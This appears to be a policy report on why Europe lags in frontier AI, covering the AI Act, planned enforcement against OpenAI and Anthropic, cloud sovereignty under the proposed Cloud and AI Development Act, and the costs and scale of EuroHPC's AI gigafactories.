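Both sides of the argument cite *The future of European competitiveness*, which Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission in 2024. Draghi reported that the gap between EU and American output had grown from about 15 per cent in 2002 to 30 per cent in 2023, mostly because of slower productivity growth. He attributed much of this to Europe's failure to build large technology companies. No EU company worth more than €100 billion had started from scratch in the previous fifty years.

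Mario Draghi's report gives regulation as one of several reasons Europe lags. It counts about 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and criticises overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act. It also cites scarce risk capital, expensive energy and a divided market, but does not measure how much each problem contributes. A year later Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk stage of the AI Act, but said that the Code of Practice had clarified developers' responsibilities.

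The AI Act cannot have caused most of Europe's lag. European cloud providers had already lost about half their market share by 2022, and American developers released more than ten times as many notable models as European ones in 2024, a year before the Act's duties on models began. Its duties on high-risk systems still do not apply. Firms may have held back investment in anticipation of the Act, but the 2021 draft did not cover general-purpose models.

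The GDPR is a better candidate because it has applied since 2018 and there is good evidence that it had economic costs. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found that after it took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and new apps arrived at half the previous rate. Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones before and after the law and estimated that it raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent. Such before-and-after comparisons can show that a law caused a change. Neither study examined the training of frontier models, which uses large amounts of public text and for which compute is the main expense.

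The Commission estimated in 2021 that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and another €3,000 to €7,500 for checks, together 5 to 9 per cent of its price. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, calculated that a small firm could pay up to €400,000. The second figure is higher mainly because it includes setting up a quality-management system from scratch, which a medical-device manufacturer already has but a new software company probably does not.

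These estimates predate the final law and rely on assumptions about hours and wages, so they can show which firms would find compliance expensive but not whether Europe would have produced more AI without the Act. They also concern firms that build products, and a company can train a frontier model without selling any high-risk system. High costs for those firms could still indirectly reduce the revenue of a developer such as Mistral by slowing the use of AI in Europe.

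The duties on models themselves are cheap for a large developer but could be expensive for a small one. If meeting them took 100 people at $300,000 each, the cost would be $30 million a year, equal to 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue in June 2025 and all of Mistral's revenue for 2024. Mistral would need far fewer people, and the Code allows smaller companies simpler methods, but its costs would not fall in proportion to its sales, so the duties favour the largest companies, which are American.

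Firms often blame regulation. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups by the appliedAI Initiative, half expected the AI Act to slow innovation and 16 per cent were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development. Such surveys show what worries firms, but firms that dislike a law have a reason to exaggerate and can easily say they might leave. Eurostat's broader survey covers several obstacles. Among firms that considered using AI but did not, lack of expertise is the reason given most often, although legal uncertainty is also common.

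Mistral's American and Chinese competitors owe the same duties as it does on models they sell in the EU, and they also face American state laws or Chinese security assessments at home. American developers face lawsuits too, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The Next Web reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train.

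A better version of the argument is that an American start-up can grow for years on domestic sales and comply with European law once it can afford to, whereas a European start-up usually finds its first customers in Europe and so has to pay for compliance from the beginning. This probably puts small European companies at a disadvantage, but it supports lighter duties on small firms more than weaker rules on frontier models.

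A shortage of capital is a more convincing explanation than strict regulation for Europe's lag at the frontier. Draghi found that EU funds raise 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 per cent in the United States. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in 2025, while OpenAI announced a round of $40 billion. Strict rules may put some investors off, so the two explanations overlap, but European venture capital was scarce long before the GDPR. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who follows the Act, told The Next Web that Europe still lacks the capital to finance its own alternatives.

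Electricity prices matter less than their prominence suggests. European companies pay two to three times as much for power as American ones, according to Draghi, but Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy makes up only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model. European prices would therefore raise the total by 2 to 12 per cent. Connecting enough power to a large data centre is a separate and probably more serious problem.

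The International Monetary Fund has estimated that barriers within the EU's market are equivalent to a tariff of about 110 per cent on services. The figure is probably too high, because the method infers barriers from how little countries trade, and people also buy at home because of language and habit. Still, a start-up facing 27 versions of company, tax and employment law will find it harder to grow than one in Texas. This explanation partly supports critics of regulation, since many of these barriers are laws, but they are mostly national laws that the AI Act did not create and could not remove. A lack of talent is a weaker explanation, since Europe trains many good researchers and loses some to employers with more money and compute.

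If regulation were the main cause of Europe's lag in AI, the United Kingdom and Japan should be doing better. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, but it produced no more notable models in 2025 than France did. Japan also regulates AI lightly and has no developer at the frontier, while China regulates public AI services quite strictly and comes second. Countries differ in too many ways for a handful of cases to settle the question.

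The Commission expected its digital simplification package, including the AI Omnibus, to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. Draghi estimated that the EU needs an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment every year. Simpler rules may well be worth having, especially for small firms, but they are unlikely to close Europe's gap in frontier AI. Weakening the duties on models would mostly help the American companies that already lead.

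### Holding or failing in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The Commission's planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic are the first real test of whether it will enforce the duties on models under American pressure. Bloomberg noted that they could escalate tensions with Washington. They would also come while the United States is considering new tariffs, with comments due by 5 January 2027 and hearings beginning on 25 January. If the Commission opens the cases during those weeks, that will be fairly good evidence that trade threats do not determine when it acts.

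A delay beyond January would be harder to interpret, because the Commission may need more time to resolve the difficult legal question of whether the Act covers models in testing. It would be more worrying if officials also stopped asking the companies for evidence, or if the delay ended soon after a trade agreement. New guidelines that exempted accidents during testing while the cases were pending would be a clear failure, because the Commission would have given up its main legal argument before any court had considered it.

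The Commission could also settle the cases by accepting commitments from the companies. The rules would hold if the companies agreed to changes they had not already made, such as letting outside experts inspect their test environments, with deadlines that the Commission could check. If the commitments only repeated what OpenAI and Anthropic announced after the incidents, the Commission would close the cases without changing anything.

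If EU judges ruled that the Act does not cover models in testing, the ruling would show that the law is narrower than the Commission thought, not that the EU had given way to pressure. The Parliament and the Council could then amend it. A small fine alone would be weak evidence of American influence, since the Act requires fines to be proportionate. Harsher treatment of a Chinese or European developer for a similar incident would be better evidence.

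It may take years to tell whether the rules have withstood the pressure. The Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later, after Trump had returned to office and begun threatening tariffs. At that pace, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028, so the lack of one in 2027 would not show that the Commission had backed down.

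## What technological sovereignty means for AI

Washington can press Europe harder when Europeans depend on what American companies sell. European politicians call the remedy technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to use and govern essential technology without another state being able to cut it off or dictate its use. The Commission's Joint Research Centre defines it more loosely, as the capacity for strategic independence in the digital domain "while remaining open and connected to global networks" (quoted in European Parliamentary Research Service, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026). A government could claim to meet that definition with almost any policy.

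### Four things the word covers

People use "sovereign" to mean that data centres are on European soil, that operators are European, that a service is immune from foreign legal orders and remote shut-off, or that chips and models are under European control. A service can have any of these properties without the others.

Keeping data on European soil is the easiest part of technological sovereignty to achieve. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run data centres around Frankfurt, so a German ministry can rent computing power from them without its files leaving Germany. The ministry would still depend on a company that must obey American courts and sanctions.

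A European operator may run mostly on American chips. The French cloud company OVHcloud rents out Nvidia processors, and if Washington stopped exports to France, OVHcloud could keep using the ones it owned but could not replace them or buy more. European ownership also doesn't guarantee immunity from foreign courts. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order for OVHcloud to give Canadian police customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud has a business in Canada, which gave the court a way to apply pressure.

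S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, sells Google's cloud software from data centres it controls in France. This probably protects customers from an American warrant addressed to Google. But S3NS relies on Google for updates, and cloud software without security updates soon becomes unsafe.

A model can also be under European control when the infrastructure beneath it is not. For example, a Spanish company can use a Mistral model through Microsoft's cloud, where everything beneath the model is American. If a hospital instead downloads a Chinese open-weight model to its own servers, nobody abroad can switch the model off, but developers in China decided how to train it.

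| Example | European soil | European operator | Immune from foreign orders and shut-off | European chips and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud in Frankfurt | yes | no | no | no |
| OVHcloud with Nvidia chips | yes | yes | mostly | no |
| S3NS with Google's software | yes | yes | mostly, while updates continue | no |
| Mistral's model on Microsoft's cloud in Europe | yes | no | no | model only |
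| Chinese open-weight model on a hospital's own servers | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Dependence on American clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, operators of very large cloud data centres. Together they hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud market by sales, and few other providers are large enough to replace them. Customers also find it hard to leave because they build their software on databases and tools that only one provider offers. The EU's Data Act obliges providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027, but customers must still rewrite any software that depends on their old provider's tools.

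The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, even if they store it in Europe. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin. Investigators need a warrant or other legal order, and they must convince a judge to obtain the content of messages. But the GDPR recognises foreign orders for personal data only under an international agreement, and the EU and the United States have not concluded one for this purpose. An American provider may therefore be unable to comply with both laws.

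In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He added that this had not happened. The risk seems real, but as far as anyone has shown, it has seldom affected European governments.

Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. This works less well for AI because a model normally has to process a document in readable form, which exposes the text in the server's memory. Some newer chips can keep that memory encrypted, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American.

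The CLOUD Act covers only the disclosure of data, but Washington can use sanctions and export controls to shut down a service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court.

Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with a German operating company and staff resident in the EU. The Commission doubts that such offers solve the problem because, in its view, foreign laws still apply to them to the same extent and disruption remains possible.

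### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which deals with both the shortage of data centres and the dependence on foreign providers. It would triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Governments would designate acceleration zones, each covered by one general permit, and would have to decide on any further permits within 12 months.

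The Commission's target of tripling data centre capacity in five to seven years means growth of 17 to 25 per cent a year. Europe 2031 estimates that the world's AI capacity more than doubles every year. The target covers all data centres, including those for ordinary business software, and AI data centres may grow faster than the rest. Even so, if the EU only met the target, its share of world AI compute would probably fall.

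The proposal does not restrict who may build in the zones. American companies could use the faster permits, and the European Pirate Party has warned that this might strengthen their position. This part of the proposal therefore promotes data centres on European soil without favouring European operators.

Rules on public purchasing are meant to help those operators. They sort cloud services into four "assurance levels", and each public body would have to buy at the level that suits its work. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, published on Mondaq by the law firm William Fry, gives the Commission's assumptions about how much public-sector work belongs at levels 1, 2 and 4, which leave about 9 per cent for level 3.

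| Level | Main requirements, each level adding to the one before | Who checks | Expected share of public-sector workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; servers and customer data in the EU | the provider itself, subject to official recognition | about 70% |
| 2 | Staff and technical support in the EU; safeguards against foreign access, shut-off and sanctions; no training of foreign AI on customers' data | independent auditor | about 20% |
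| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has recognised the country; staff with EU citizenship | independent auditor | about 9% |
| 4 | No exception for recognised countries; no foreign control over how the software develops; the highest grade of security certificate | independent auditor | about 1% |

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the detailed criteria. A foreign-controlled provider fails even level 1 if its home country requires it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws within two days, so this condition probably excludes Chinese-controlled clouds, while American ones can pass.

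Level 2 is harder to predict. An American-owned provider would have to show that it had prevented its home government from reading customers' data or interrupting the service. A senior EU official has said that Amazon and Google could qualify. A provider that cannot decrypt its customers' data might well satisfy an auditor that the data is protected. Showing that the service is safe from interruption would be more difficult, because an American parent company cannot lawfully ignore a sanctions order. If auditors were strict about interruption, American companies would lose access to about 30 per cent of the work, rather than 10.

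At level 3, the Commission could admit providers from a country that meets six conditions. The country needs an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, and it must open its cloud market and its public contracts to European providers. Its laws must not let it obtain data in conflict with EU rules, force providers to disrupt their services, or force them to withhold their newest technology. On a plain reading, the United States fails the last three conditions because of the CLOUD Act, sanctions and export controls. Virkkunen conceded that the highest levels would be very difficult for American companies while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

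The Commission has been more lenient than the Court of Justice before. It found American data protection adequate in 2000 and 2016, and the Court struck down both decisions. The Commission adopted a third adequacy decision in 2023. Official recognition of the United States would also be an obvious demand for Washington to make in trade talks.

The criteria do not cover hardware at any level, so a cloud can reach level 4 on Nvidia processors. Some critics argue that nobody can reach level 4 without full control of the chips, according to FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026). The criteria do not require this, but the critics may turn out to be right for AI services. Nvidia's processors need Nvidia's drivers, which are software, and level 4 rules out foreign control over the software's development. An auditor who applied that rule to drivers would have to fail almost every AI cloud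 in Europe.

Public bodies could still buy an unrecognised service if no adequate alternative exists, if a recent tender attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that the proposal does not define disproportionate cost, whereas the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act presumes it when the cost difference exceeds 25 per cent. The law firm expects competitors to challenge purchases made under the cost exception. A separate rule would give bidders that contribute to European technology up to 15 points out of 120.

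### The Parliament's draft

In November 2026 Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, presented their draft amendments. Van Lanschot warned that critical systems run on foreign technology "and someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

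The Commission would let each government decide which level each of its activities needs, but could overrule those decisions. Solier and van Lanschot want a common list. *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, from the British technology trade association techUK, gives critical health information, tax records and social security as examples of level 3, and defence, intelligence and classified information as examples of level 4. Solier and van Lanschot would give public bodies six months to leave a service that fell short, while the Commission proposed up to 12.

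The draft would also extend the system to private companies in critical sectors such as energy, banking and transport. The Commission's text lets these companies assess their cloud services voluntarily, but allows assessment to be made compulsory. Under the amendment, they would all have to assess which of their activities are critical and whether those need level 2, 3 or 4. A bank might need level 3 for its payment system but no change for its marketing.

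Both members fear "label shopping", in which a provider settles where officials are lenient. Under the proposal, the country where a provider has its main establishment would evaluate its application. Other countries would have 60 days to object, and the Commission could settle disputes, but after recognition only the home country would handle enforcement. The GDPR has a similar arrangement, which left most major cases waiting in Ireland.

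The Council's draft moves in the other direction by removing defence and national security from the law. Those are the main uses for level 4, so little would remain at that level. The Parliament's committees plan to vote in March 2027 and the full Parliament in April, before negotiations with the Council. The rules would apply a year after the law takes effect, so public bodies are unlikely to have to change provider before mid-2028.

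### Objections to the proposal

Several stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes it as a risk-based approach to purchasing that does not exclude foreign providers. That description fits levels 1 and 2, which mostly set conditions that a foreign-owned company can try to meet. Level 3 tests who owns the company, so it does treat foreign providers differently. The EU would have to justify this under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which allows measures necessary to protect public order. Necessity is easier to argue for police files than for a municipal library's catalogue, and the levels reflect that difference.

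The UK has no CLOUD Act, but British companies would still fail the ownership test unless the Commission recognised the UK. techUK puts the cost to the British economy at £19.55 billion to £22.34 billion over five years, or 41 to 47 per cent of projected growth. These percentages look far too high, because they imply total growth of only about £48 billion over five years, which is closer to one year's growth for an economy of roughly £3 trillion. The estimate also assumes that British companies lose all public contracts at levels 3 and 4.

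Euronews' *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* (2026) reports criticism that tripling capacity would take "intrusive market engineering". A more practical objection is that European providers may be too small to take on the work. techUK argues that strict deadlines would create demand for European services that nobody can yet supply, and would leave public bodies with worse technology. This seems right about the six-month limit, especially if the limit were extended to private companies. The exception for public bodies that have no alternative would soften the effect, but it would also delay their shift to European providers for as long as those providers stayed small.

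Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, objects that the Commission recommends only level 2 for the police, the courts and border control, and calls the result institutionalised dependence. Critics also point to the possible recognition of the United States and to partnerships such as S3NS, which would qualify at level 3 despite using American software. The Commission could also rewrite the criteria by delegated act. The Parliament's draft would prevent it from weakening them this way, at a time when Washington is pressing for weaker criteria.

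Critics who say the proposal excludes foreigners are mostly talking about level 3 and above, which covers a tenth of public-sector work. Those who say it changes too little are mostly talking about the rest.

### Dependence on models

On 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission presented its proposal, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the most capable models. The order applied to all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Mondaq reports. The company called the order a misunderstanding that it expected to resolve. The government did not publish the order's legal basis.

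The assurance levels would have done little about this exposure, although Mondaq presents it as what the package is designed to reduce. The European Commission proposal counts the delivery of a remotely hosted AI system as a cloud service but excludes the system itself and its underlying model. An auditor would therefore check whether Washington could shut down the server but, on the most natural reading, not whether it could withdraw the model running on it. A ministry that bought a level 4 cloud service could still suddenly lose its model.

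European customers could still use other models in June, including American ones that the order did not cover. They lost one developer's newest capability, a much smaller loss than a general ban would cause. An open-weight model on a European server would have kept working in either case.

Some models never reach ordinary customers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI likewise restricted the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos only after months of negotiation, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute already had a working relationship with the American laboratories.

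Letting ENISA test a model does little to directly help a bank or an electricity network. These companies need to run the model on their own software to repair flaws before criminals find them, which they can do only if the developer selects them. Neither the AI Act nor the new proposal gives them a right to be selected. It is unclear how many European companies were selected in 2026. The developers made the selection, and the June order showed that Washington could overrule them.

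The Commission does not plan to end this dependence soon, although its June proposal lists frontier models among eight "grand challenges" for research. In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to gain the most from it, but did need its own compute for national security. But a strategy of applying other people's models works only as long as the developers and their governments are willing to supply them.

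### Whether Europe needs sovereignty to enforce its rules

Some advocates of sovereignty argue that Europe cannot enforce rules on suppliers it cannot do without. A regulator's strongest sanction is to exclude a company from the market. If the exclusion would hurt European hospitals and ministries more than the company, the company can ignore the rule, knowing that the regulator will not go through with it. On this view, Europe would need its own clouds and models before it could enforce its laws on foreign suppliers.

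Enforcement of EU rules depends only partly on the threat of excluding companies from the European market. The Commission fined Google in July 2026, even though Europeans rely on the company for search, phones and email. Companies with European offices, customers and bank accounts can lose a good deal from fines alone. Exclusion matters mainly for companies that have few assets in Europe or refuse to change a dangerous product.

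It also assumes that Europe has no substitute, which is usually false for a single model developer. The Commission could order one American model off the market, and most users would manage with a rival's. Cloud providers are harder to replace. The proposal allows public bodies up to a year to change provider, so a sudden ban on one of the three hyperscalers would do serious damage in Europe. This evidence suggests that dependence on clouds weakens enforcement more than dependence on any one model.

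The case for sovereignty is strongest when Washington acts on behalf of all American companies. If it restricts them all, European customers can't switch to another American supplier and would have trouble finding European replacements. The Commission can still enforce its rules, but it has to expect a response that harms Europe more than the dispute is worth. Such restrictions would also deprive American companies of European sales, roughly a fifth of the world market, which may be why Washington has so far relied more on the threat of tariffs.

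More European suppliers would not necessarily make enforcement stricter. Mistral joined the 2025 campaign to pause the AI Act, and governments tend to protect companies they regard as national assets. Most other substitutes for American models are Chinese open-weight models, whose developers are the hardest for the Commission to punish.

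## AI factories and gigafactories measured against frontier data centres

The EU is trying to build its own supply of compute through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a Luxembourg-based body that it runs with 38 participating states and three private members. EuroHPC has installed 12 public supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany. It is also bringing its AI factories into operation this year and is still collecting bids for a second AI programme, AI gigafactories.

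An AI factory is a public supercomputer suited to AI, with staff who help start-ups and researchers use it. EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), a March slide deck, lists 19 AI factories and 13 smaller linked "antennas", at a combined cost of €2.6 billion. The largest should each have around 25,000 advanced AI processors. Users apply for computing time. Scientific AI projects go through about a month of review and then get a fixed allocation for a year, while the largest scientific projects wait six months for a decision. Small companies have quicker routes.

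An AI gigafactory is closer to a commercial data centre. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require at least 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium site and 100,000 for a large one, while JUPITER has about 24,000. EuroHPC wants the newest processors, so a site could meet the minimum with far fewer physical chips. In November Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips, which pushed bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive products.

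### Who builds the sites and who pays

A consortium of companies and investors finances, builds and operates each gigafactory. EuroHPC and 18 member states buy part of its computing time for their own users, and the consortium sells the rest. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public money as an anchor customer, whose guaranteed purchases make private investors more willing to pay for the rest of the project.

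EuroHPC explained the sequence to bidders in June, in slides that it called preliminary (EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026)):

1. The winning consortium signs a framework contract and a first contract for computing time.
2. It has up to 18 months to install the first phase, with its own or borrowed money.
3. EuroHPC checks that the site works and then pays every quarter for the time delivered.
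4. The consortium has up to 12 more months to expand to full size, if the public money for the second phase exists by then.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Chips in phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | at least 25,000 | at least 40,000 |
| Chips in phase 2 | at least 75,000 | at least 100,000 |
| EU money, phase 1 | up to €100m | up to €200m |
| EU money, phase 2 | up to €400m | up to €800m |
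| Total with matching national money | up to €1bn | up to €2bn |

If all seven sites received the maximum, the public total would be €10 billion, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion of private investment on top. But the first phase provides only €2 billion of the public money, half from the EU and half from member states. The other €8 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, starting in 2028, which governments have not agreed. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the committed sum at about €1 billion, which matches the EU's share of the first phase.

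The Czech newspaper e15 reports in *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* that the Commission has halved its planned support from €20 billion. That may be unfair, because the March slides give €20 billion as the total cost of the infrastructure.

Public money can cover up to a third of a site's investment in computing equipment. In answers published before the call, EuroHPC JU counted chips, memory, storage, networking, cooling and software as equipment, but excluded the building and general utilities. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays a report by the Reporter portal, quotes critics who claim that the money covers only the chips. They seem to be wrong about software, but they are right that the public share of the full cost will be well below a third, because the consortium also pays for the building, staff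 and electricity.

The €2 billion ceiling for a large site is also higher than the cost estimates imply. It is a third of €6 billion, but the estimate in the March slides was €4 to €5 billion for a whole gigafactory. Interest may explain part of the difference, since the public buyers pay over several years and EuroHPC planned to compensate consortia for the cost of capital. Otherwise, either the large sites will cost more than the Commission thought in March or EuroHPC will not spend up to the ceiling.

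If €2 billion bought a third of a 100,000-chip site for five years, each chip-hour would cost about €1.40. EuroHPC scores bids partly on price and expects very competitive offers for public users, so the actual price could be lower.

### The deadlines

The Commission's president announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and officials first expected to choose the winners by the end of that year. EuroHPC launched the tender on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. In October it extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for contracts of this size have little reason to submit early.

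The two later extensions are more informative about funding. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit funds (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable and said that member states had asked for it (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)). On 25 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for large sites again, from 3 to 30 December (ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026)).

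EuroHPC's June timetable allowed about seven weeks between the bidding deadline and the ranking of bids. If EuroHPC kept to that schedule and contracts were signed soon afterwards, the first large sites would open in autumn 2028 and reach full size a year later. In November, Virkkunen said only that she hoped projects could start within a year, which could push the opening into 2029.

Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are backing the three large sites (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*). Portugal and Spain have been negotiating a joint bid. The Spanish consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*).

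Few bidders will have experience building at this scale. In June EuroHPC planned to require only that a consortium had built and run an AI facility of at least 5 megawatts (MW) in the last three years. A gigafactory would be 20 to 50 times that size.

### Megawatts, chips and money

In its March slides, the Commission put each gigafactory at around 100 to 250 MW, so seven would draw 0.7 to 1.75 gigawatts (GW). In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in the United States, at about 946 MW. That site therefore already draws about 54% to 135% of the power that Europe's whole programme would draw in about 2029.

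The tender's minimums add up to 600,000 H100-equivalents at full size and 220,000 in the first phase. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, so Colossus 2 could power around 675,000 of them. With newer chips, it would have more computing capacity than that. European consortia could exceed the minimums, because 250 MW would be enough for almost 180,000 H100s at one site.

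At full size, the seven sites would equal about 3.5 per cent of today's world capacity of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, but the world total will be much larger when they open. If capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would be about ten times as large by mid-2028, and the first phase's 220,000 chips would be little more than 0.1 per cent of it. Growth may well slow before then, but it would have to slow a great deal for the gigafactories to raise Europe's share.

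A large gigafactory could still train a model with as much compute as Grok 4, which was at the frontier in 2025 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so the run would take about 145 days.

| Chips working on nothing else | H100-equivalents | Days for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 603 |
| Large site, phase 1 | 40,000 | 362 |
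| Medium site, full size | 75,000 | 193 |
| Large site, full size | 100,000 | 145 |
| One third of a large site | 33,000 | about 435 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a publicly sponsored model, if public buyers get a third of the capacity in return for a third of the equipment cost. Europe's public machines are already large by the AI Act's measure, though. JUPITER could train a model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 12 days if it ran nothing else.

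The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares the programme's €30 billion with the more than $600 billion that large American technology companies plan to spend on data centres this year, about 20 times as much. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, gives a higher figure, but it covers the four companies' total investment, including things other than AI such as Amazon's warehouses. At that rate, they spend €30 billion in about two and a half weeks. The ratio of 20 understates the gap because it compares one year of American spending with a programme that will take several. If the €30 billion is spread over four years, each year's share is roughly an eightieth of what the four companies spend annually.

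The next American sites are larger still. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend more than $74 billion on two campuses, including a 6 GW campus in Arizona (Sean, 2026, *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses*). In November the company still needed a county permit and a power contract, so the Arizona campus may be smaller or later than planned. Even at a third of its planned size, it would be larger than the seven gigafactories combined.

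### Private projects, power and American chips

Private companies are building AI data centres in Europe without waiting for EuroHPC. In France, the Marseille start-up Sesterce announced in July 2026 that it had a building permit for a site at Alixan. In 2025, a group including the Emirati fund MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced a campus near Paris that is meant to reach 1.4 GW, about as much as all seven gigafactories combined. In Germany, the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, has promised €11 billion for a data centre at Lübbenau. These are announcements, and companies often build such campuses in stages and stop early if customers do not come.

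Some gigafactory bids build on private projects. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague and intends to run it even if it loses the tender, e15 reports. In such a case, public money would buy computing time and perhaps a larger site, but the data centre would exist without it. Nokia, the Swedish telecoms company Telia, the cloud providers Verda and Nscale, and the energy-storage company Skeleton are bidding together for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

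In 2025 the energy think tank Ember reported average waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in Europe's main data-centre hubs, such as Frankfurt and Dublin. A consortium with 18 months to open its first phase therefore needs a connection already secured or a government willing to provide one. On 26 November, Portugal's government declared the national bid to be of strategic interest and guaranteed it up to 260 megavolt-amperes of grid capacity if it wins. That is roughly 260 MW, enough for a gigafactory at the top of the Commission's range.

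Higher electricity prices cost less than a late grid connection. A site drawing 150 MW all year uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours. If European power cost €50 more per megawatt-hour than American power, the operator would pay an extra €66 million a year. An investment of €4.5 billion spread over five years is €900 million a year, so the extra electricity cost would add about 7 per cent. That is enough for electricity prices to matter in a price competition, which favours bids from the Nordic countries, where power is often cheap.

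Most of the chips will be American. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm after the EU's trade deal with Washington, to help consortia buy chips. The letters may help a consortium get a place in Nvidia's queue, but they do not bind the US government, which decides on export licences. The tender allows hardware from Europe and "likeminded countries", and EuroHPC encourages consortia to consider European chips in the second phase if they are competitive.

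EuroHPC wants gigafactories to be immune from foreign laws with effects in Europe, but its June slides also require consortia that use American processors to comply with any US restrictions on the processors' use. These two conditions conflict. An American export ban would also put at risk the second phase, which accounts for 380,000 of the 600,000 planned H100-equivalents.

### What public compute would buy for governance

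Governments could use computing time in at least four ways that affect who controls frontier AI, and these uses require very different amounts. EuroHPC and the member states may allocate or resell the time they buy, so they could reserve some for any of the four. The estimates below are rough, and their assumptions could be wrong by a factor of several.

| Use | Chips needed (H100-equivalents) | Smallest facility that would do |
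|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation of one frontier model | 1,000 for about five weeks | part of an AI factory |
| A large safety-research programme | about 10,000 all year | nearly half of JUPITER |
| AI assistants for 10 million public employees | about 70,000 in working hours | a medium gigafactory |
| Training a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 for 145 days | a large gigafactory |

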